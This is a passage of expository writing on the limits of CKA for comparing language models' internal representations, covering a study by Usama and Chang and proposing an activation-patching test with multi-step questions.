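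Two models may also differ at the last input token only in how they begin their answers. A model that solves a problem step by step does much of the computation over the following tokens, which the comparison leaves out.

CKA also does not rise and fall consistently with shared methods. On school mathematics, it was higher for problems most models solved (0.89) than for those most failed (0.76). Usama and Chang suggest that few methods lead to a correct answer in mathematics, so successful models have to work alike. On science questions, CKA was lower for the problems most models solved, which they attribute to science having several valid ways to reason. Both explanations are plausible, but Usama and Chang offered them after seeing the results and did not independently measure which method a model used.

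Questions with a known intermediate step would allow a more direct test. To name the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, a model might first identify France and then Paris. A researcher could replace the activations that represent France with those for Japan, then check whether the answer changes to Tokyo and at what depth the replacement no longer changes the answer. If two models with low late-layer CKA responded similarly across many such questions, they would be following much the same steps despite their different late-layer representations.
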